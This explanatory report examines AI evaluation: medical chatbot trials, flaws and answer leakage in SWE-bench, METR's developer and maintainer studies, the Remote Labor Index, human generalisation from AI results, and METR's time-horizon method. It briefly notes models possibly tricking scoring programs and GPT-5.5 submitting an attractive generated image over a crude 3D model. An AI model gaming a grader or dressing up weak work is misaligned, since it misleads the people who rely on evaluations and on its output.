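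The patients' doctors received AMIE's transcript and suggestions before the appointment, although some didn't read them. The reviewers were therefore partly comparing AMIE with doctors who had seen its work. The suggestions could also have influenced the final diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for the 52 patients without a test-confirmed diagnosis, which would fit such an influence, but these patients may also have had simpler illnesses. Its accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a test-confirmed diagnosis.

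A supervising doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reported the study under that headline in October 2026, after The Lancet published it. "Safely" is a lot to conclude from about 100 conversations. Even if the true rate of conversations that needed stopping were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the supervisors clarified or corrected something in three cases. (Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six.)

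Patients' own opinions of how well a chatbot prepared them are a poor substitute for such checks. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with an upcoming doctor's visit to either a plain chatbot or one that led them through structured preparation. Of those who answered the survey, 74% felt prepared after the structured version and 57% after the plain one. Doctors who reviewed some of the conversations also preferred the structured version overall, but their ratings of individual conversations didn't correlate significantly with the patients' ratings.

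If asking questions first helps, it matters whether the chatbots people use do it. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four invented cases (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Nine of the twelve first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the first replies gave such advice.

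Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply to a patient who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of them asked without it. The patient revealed only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can be fatal. Four cases, each run once per model, are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and the models did correct most of the dangerous plans that patients mentioned later. But the same thing had gone wrong in the Oxford trial, where the user left out a decisive fact and the model didn't ask for it.

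Newer systems still have trouble choosing what a patient should do, the measure on which the Oxford models did worst even without human users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, under varying conditions. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the format of such tests accounts for some of the failures, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. A later comparison of three models on questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found that GPT-5.5 did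 best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care.

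## Software and paid work: benchmark success compared with usable results

A computer can check much of a programmer's work by running it. SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, was the standard test of AI models' programming from August 2024 until early 2026. It resembles real work much more than the bar exam does, but many of the patches that passed it were not good enough to use.

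### How SWE-bench scores a repair

Open-source projects publish their code, and anyone can report a fault by opening an "issue". To fix it, a programmer writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and submits it as a pull request. The maintainers, who are responsible for the code, then merge the patch into the project or ask for changes.

Each SWE-bench task is built from an issue that a human programmer has already fixed in one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model gets the issue text and the code as it was before the repair, and it edits the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the repair works. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the edit, which shows that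 the edit hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Some tasks in the original 2023 version of SWE-bench were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Tests can check that a function returns the right number, but not whether the next programmer will understand the code or whether its names and layout follow the project's conventions. They also miss damage to any behaviour that nobody wrote a test for. Maintainers often have requirements that the issue doesn't mention, such as including tests and documentation with a new feature. No maintainer might therefore be willing to merge a patch that passes all of SWE-bench's tests for an issue.

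### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

Its engineers audited 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one task, the model had to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of certain notes in the code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in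 the issue. One of these tasks came from a patch that fixed three faults, but the model received a description of only one.

The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could earn fairly. OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

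Leaked answers, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. Google's model did so for one task given only the task's ID.

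OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world programming ability. Its evidence of leaks is strong, but it did not estimate how many points the leaks had added to any model's score. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model that scores 80% must have passed some broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete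 repairs could pass.

Both benchmarks have a problem that comes from their source. As OpenAI points out, programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular repair, whose details they had often settled in long discussions with maintainers. The tests weren't meant to cover every acceptable solution that someone might write after reading only the issue.

### What project maintainers accepted

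METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) replaced the automated tests with reviews by project maintainers, who normally decide whether to merge a patch. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 of the 500 tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

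The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier or under other reviewers. Because review is partly a matter of taste, METR treated 68% as the best any programmer could expect and divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automated ones, and about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their projects' history, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. But the gap appeared in all three projects.

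Many of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the issue even though they had passed every test. The acceptance rate also understated progress between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches now had only style problems.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor whose patch needs work normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not regard its result as a limit on what the models can do. METR favored the models in one respect by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run.

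The size of the gap matters for any conclusion that depends on an absolute score. On METR's time-horizon measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judged its work. The evidence that the gap was growing is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to about 4 points a year when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

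The Decoder covered the study under the headline *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This is close to METR's own summary, but it omits the human baseline. Readers who assume that maintainers accept nearly all human code will overestimate how far the AI patches fell short of human ones.

### Developers with and without AI

Most employers want to know whether their programmers get more done with AI (uplift), and don't need a model to write a patch alone. METR measured uplift in early 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

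Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that the maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half of the code that passes the tests still needs work, a developer has to find and fix the problems, and someone who knows the project well may be faster writing the code from scratch.

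The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been very small. The participants were also experts working on familiar code, who perhaps had the least to gain from AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general. Its finding about the developers' beliefs may be more widely useful, because companies often rely on their staff's estimates of how much time AI saves.

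METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
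| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some who expected the most from it refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

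For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

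METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much. It bases this view partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence than their opinions, because they gave up paid work by refusing. But they may refuse because working without AI has become tedious, even if it isn't much slower. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

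Epoch AI examined 7,524 patches merged between April 2025 and June 2026 into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of contributors' working days, the estimate came to more than 24 hours. Because the project had merged this code, the study avoids the main weakness of SWE-bench. But the hours are AI estimates, and a patch merged on one day may include work from several earlier days.

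### Freelance projects

Unlike software, which has unusually good automated tests, most paid work has none. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans, product designs and computer games. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

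An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional and produces its own version of the work. Three people then compare the two versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Together these were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Judges found 45.6% of the agents' work poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete. Some videos ran for a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes. The successes were mainly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation.

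The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all the projects failed, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of them would agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how consistently the judges handled borderline cases. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the risk of false successes by checking every piece of AI work that the judges had passed.

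Models did much better on other tests of the period. Mazeika and colleagues cite GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, on which models were already close to human experts in areas such as writing and web research. The two results are compatible, because a model can be good at many parts of a job and still fail to deliver a whole project that a client would pay for.

The gap between the index and those tests then narrowed quickly. The table combines the 2025 result with the 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

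| Published | Best agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues wrote that AI systems were "far from capable" of doing the varied work of remote labour on their own. That was a fair description in October 2025, but within 13 months the best rate was more than 16 times higher. Readers were wrong to take the 2.5% as a lasting limit on AI, or as proof that earlier benchmark gains had been meaningless.

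There were signs of this at the time. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare the agents' work directly, including failed projects, and newer models generally did better than older ones. The automation rate couldn't reflect this improvement because it counts a failed project as zero, however close it came to succeeding.

An all-or-nothing score can also rise very quickly once the work is nearly good enough, because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as they do for the steps of a job. If a client has ten independent requirements and a model has a 70% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten in only 2.8% of projects. At 92% each, it meets all ten in 43%.

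Some of the increase came from better elicitation. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 or more. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The published rates don't show how much of the increase came from this help and how much from better models. But the models clearly mattered, since GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% with the same kind of help as Fable 5.

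The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. The center had adjusted it to match human decisions on earlier models, but it rated the work of new models far too highly.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of its 3D model. It submitted a crude 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see how crude the model is, and AI agents were still bad at using 3D software. The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, but it could not show how much of their work a client would accept. Automation rates are comparable only if the same kind of judge produced them.

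The index is still a proxy for paid work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* presented a share of 240 selected projects as a share of all freelance jobs. The selection left out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The professionals who had completed the projects also supplied the briefs, which ensured that no necessary information was missing. A working freelancer often has to find out what the client wants.

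Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the index rise. But they argue that even a high score wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are too self-contained.

The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours. A freelancer can't conclude from a 41.3% average that AI can do about four in ten of their own projects, because the figure might be close to zero for one speciality and far higher for another.

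Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research. In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks. It failed all of them, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the best models were meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including Fable 5.2, which had reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

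## How people extend one AI result to other tasks

Nobody can test an AI model on every task they might give it. Someone who has seen a model answer a chemistry question well has to guess whether it can also plan a diet or write to the bank. Economists and computer scientists have studied these guesses, mostly by showing people a small piece of an AI's work and asking what they expect it to do next.

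### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

where f is the model, x′ is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a question the person hasn't seen it answer. The value of b is the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer x correctly. If someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of answering a question about metabolism, sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the estimate to 45%, then b has fallen from 0.60 to 0.45.

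The researchers measured these changes in paid survey participants recruited through the website Prolific. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems meant to be difficult for language models.

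In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most estimates didn't change. For example, people learn nothing about an AI's arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and collected 18,972 examples in all.

BERT could also predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that had and one that hadn't, it picked the right one 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's answer was correct. People's guesses therefore depend in a predictable way on what the questions are about. Wrong answers also seem to affect people's estimates more often than right ones. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

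Extending one result to another task can mislead people even when the two tasks look closely related. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that the model could do a line of arithmetic. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

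### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which people's guesses about what a model can do make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

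Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. The user gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with the weaker model.

To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

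score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability the person gave to a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who is 70% confident scores 0.7 if the model is right and 0.3α if it is wrong. An α of 1 suits a person who would use the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits someone who would use it only when at least 99% confident, perhaps to check a drug dose. The researchers rescaled the averages so that 1 is the best possible score.

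| Model | Uses the model if over 50% confident | Uses the model if over 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

One paper that tested eight models found that GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally, and lowest when mistakes were penalized very heavily. The paper concludes that larger models can give people false confidence.

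The reversal is very small, though. With an α of 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are in a model on the questions it gets wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so this misplaced confidence was a little over 60% for each. The scores also come from a sample of 500 question pairs, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think. The example with the two mathematics models is sound, but the data are weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse to rely on than Alpaca.

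People can also lose the benefit of a better model by checking its work less. Suppose an old model makes a serious mistake in 10% of the letters it drafts, and a clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of the letters go out with one. A new model makes mistakes in only 5%, but the clerk now skims and catches 40% of them, so 3% go out with one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. It counts the time saved on checking as a benefit, because people can do more work, and finds that a larger model can still reduce the total value of the work if people overestimate the model. If people underestimate it, the value still rises with model size, but more slowly. The paper has no participants, so it can't show how often people make either error.

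### Problems that are hard for people

People seem to base much of what they expect from an AI on what they would expect from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right. Its success rate was about the same on problems that nearly all adults got right as on problems that most got wrong.

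A group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results, and on average gave it about a 90% chance of getting the easiest problems right and a 65% chance on the hardest. Another 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, and their average estimates fell from about 85% to 30%. The participants therefore expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, but with a smaller drop than a person would have. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

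Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate of how likely it was to solve another. By the study's regression estimates, a success on a typical hard problem raised their confidence by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions would make sense if they were judging a person, because someone who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too.

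These estimates aren't foolish for an AI either, if a person knows nothing about how it performs. They were wrong because ChatGPT's results on these problems were unrelated to how hard people find them, and the participants had no way of knowing that. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim this holds for all models. Their evidence is about how people reason, which may change more slowly than the models do.

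In a further experiment, participants could learn from 60 problems, half easy and half hard. For each one, they chose whether to give it to a person or an AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants had to assign ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

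The researchers also varied how they presented the AI. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, while others saw a "black box".

| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems, people for easy ones | 55% | 73% |

After watching the AI outperform people on hard problems, a third of the first group gave it the easy ones as well. The mistake did little harm, since using the AI for everything would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. It could do much more harm at work if the AI were far worse than people at the easy part of a job.

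The finding that the black box led to better decisions is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but not more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they added the labels "grade school" and "high school" and recruited the 117 people in the table. In both groups, most chose the best plan, so experience can teach people that an AI's strengths differ from their own.

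### Reading an exam score as if a person had earned it

Suppose a model scores 90% on a qualifying exam for tax advisers, and a shopkeeper is thinking of using it for her tax return. She has forgotten to mention her income from abroad, so the return will be wrong unless someone asks about it.

Suppose 90% of people who pass the exam would ask about foreign income, compared with 40% of those who fail. The exam doesn't test this habit, but people pick it up in training, so a pass is good evidence that a human adviser will ask. Now suppose that 40% of AI models would ask, whether or not they can pass. If the shopkeeper treats the model's passing score as a person's, she will think there is a 90% chance that it will ask. The real chance is 40%, the same as for a model that failed.

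The next day she sees the model add up a short column of figures incorrectly. A tax adviser who couldn't add would be alarming, so she stops using the model for anything, even finding obscure deductions, which it may do better than her accountant. She first overestimated the model because it did something hard, and now she underestimates it because it failed at something easy. She would have learned much more about how the model would handle the foreign income from a test in which clients leave out important facts than from a higher exam score.

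### Strange mistakes and lost trust

Dreyfuss and Raux found the second of those reactions outside the laboratory. ParentData.org, a pregnancy and parenting website, has a chatbot, Dewey, that matches each question to an answer the site's staff have already checked. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question and gives good advice about something else.

The researchers looked for pairs of useless answers to the same question, one an understandable mistake and the other a strange one. For example, when a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much odder. Other parents rated the answers beforehand to check that the two in each pair were about equally useless.

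The experiment had 905 participants, all of them parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each saw three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. Half the participants saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the other half saw strange ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more after the strange mistakes.

| Response | After understandable mistakes | After strange mistakes |
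|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used Dewey in the next three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The second row amounts to only about 15 people in one group and six in the other, so the choice of link is the stronger result.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that participants read too much into the strange mistakes, since Dewey's answers are mostly useful despite them. That is true of Dewey, but the experiment covered only one chatbot, so it can't show that strange mistakes are a bad guide in general. Chatbots that make more of them might also be less accurate overall. The experiment does show that people react to the kind of mistakes an AI makes as well as how often it makes them. A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong would score strange mistakes the same as any others.

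### One ability or several

People also seem to think an AI's abilities are more closely linked than a person's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 203 participants each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores.

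Participants who saw no scores expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and an AI to beat them by 3.0. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. Participants who saw an accurate partner's real scores on all 16 sets still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than the equally accurate person.

The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a score depends on the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. A more detailed version gives the test-taker a separate ability for each topic. This version fitted the participants' estimates better, so people noticed that an AI could be stronger in some topics than in others.

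But participants expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing the scores. The real scores did not support this expectation, because the topics were about as closely related for the AI systems as for the people. When an AI did worse overall than participants had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had initially underestimated it.

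The correlations that Zhu found between benchmarks give their assumption some support, because they suggest that a model with a better mathematics score will probably also be better at history. But they don't show that a model that is excellent at mathematics will also be excellent at history, which is the conclusion to avoid when deciding whether to rely on a single model. The trivia experiment also used AI systems that predate ChatGPT's successors, and it used different systems for different topics, so its result is better evidence of what people expect than of how any single model's abilities are related.

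### Guessing what an AI will choose

Many of the tasks people give an AI have no correct answer, such as deciding how much risk to take with someone's savings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made nine economic choices and then predicted what the chatbot GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. They read the exact instructions given to the chatbot and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

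| Choice | People's average | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet at poor odds, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. For the bet, the average prediction moved in the wrong direction.

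Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. Someone who gave a stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. Because participants had made their own choices first and might have just repeated them, the researchers also asked them to predict how the AI would share 200 tokens, a problem they hadn't faced themselves. People who had been generous in the earlier problems expected the AI to be more generous in this one too.

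In a follow-up, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants. They leaned towards their own choices about as much as the first group had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Assuming that others are like oneself is less of a problem for predicting people than for predicting AI. The researchers found no evidence that people who had used AI more made better predictions about it.

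GPT-4o had to choose immediately, without reasoning first, and a newer model might make choices closer to people's. The experiment also measured beliefs about an AI's preferences, and readers might be more careful when judging its abilities. But a capability score usually leaves readers to guess the model's preferences too. A model that passes a finance exam may have shown that it can calculate an investment's risk, and a cautious reader may assume that it would also be cautious with the money.

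### People who use benchmarks at work

Professionals seem to draw more limited conclusions from a good score. *More than Marketing?* is based on interviews in September 2024 with 19 people in research, product development and policy. The interviewees found benchmarks useful for comparing models or checking whether a new version was better than the last. One compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people.

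People used higher benchmark scores differently depending on their work. Some academics considered a higher score a success in itself, and one said that a paper wouldn't get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark. People in product development and policy wanted to know whether the model was good enough to use, and they could rarely tell from the score. One of them said they got very nervous when colleagues argued that a model was ready to launch because of a benchmark. Another had never seen a benchmark determine whether a model launched.

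A bad score had more influence. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. This makes sense when the test covers something the product must do. A company that can choose among several models also loses little by rejecting one.

Unlike someone reading a headline, these professionals can try a model on their own data, ask specialists to examine its answers, or run a test with users. But the researchers interviewed 19 people, some of whom they found through their own contacts, and so small a sample can't establish how most professionals behave. The interviews also relied on what people said they do, and METR's first trial of programmers showed that professionals can misjudge their own work with AI.

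### From single answers to published scores

Most of these experiments showed people single answers or asked them to predict single choices. A newer study, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), uses much the same design. Participants estimate an AI's accuracy before and after each answer, and state in advance what they would believe if its next answer were right or wrong. Researchers can then compare how people say they would react with how they do react.

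A published benchmark score summarises hundreds of answers, so it deserves more weight than a single answer. But a reader who sees only "90% on an expert exam" doesn't see the strange mistakes that might have made them cautious.

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that showed people a published benchmark score and measured what they then expected the model to do in practice. Kelly and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their participants saw scores on sets of 12 questions, but they then predicted more trivia scores, not results in real use. The biology forecasters predicted the results of a real trial, but they were not randomly assigned to see or not see a benchmark score. It is therefore uncertain how far the results above apply to people who read published benchmark scores.

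Such an experiment could use results from the Oxford medical trial. Researchers could tell only half of the participants how often the models named a relevant condition when working alone. All participants would then guess how often members of the public named one with a model's help, which the trial has already measured.

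## A case followed closely: METR's time-horizon graph

METR's time-horizon graph plots AI models by their release date and the length of software task they fail half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR published the first version in March 2025. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times feature reprinted in The Star, reports that by April 2026 AI companies were competing for the highest point on the graph, and investors were studying it for signs that the boom was speeding up or tapering off.

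METR has also published detailed explanations of what the graph doesn't show, so anyone can compare the conclusions the measurement supports with those that journalists, forecasters and critics drew from it.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 of them in the version it used in the first half of 2026. They range from looking up a fact to training a small AI model, and a computer can score each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as possible.

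The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are much rarer for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

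Each model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, in which the model works alone with a set of tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model has tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

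Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a success probability of one half. The formula uses base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of the task's length changes the odds of success by the same factor.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

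t = h / 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

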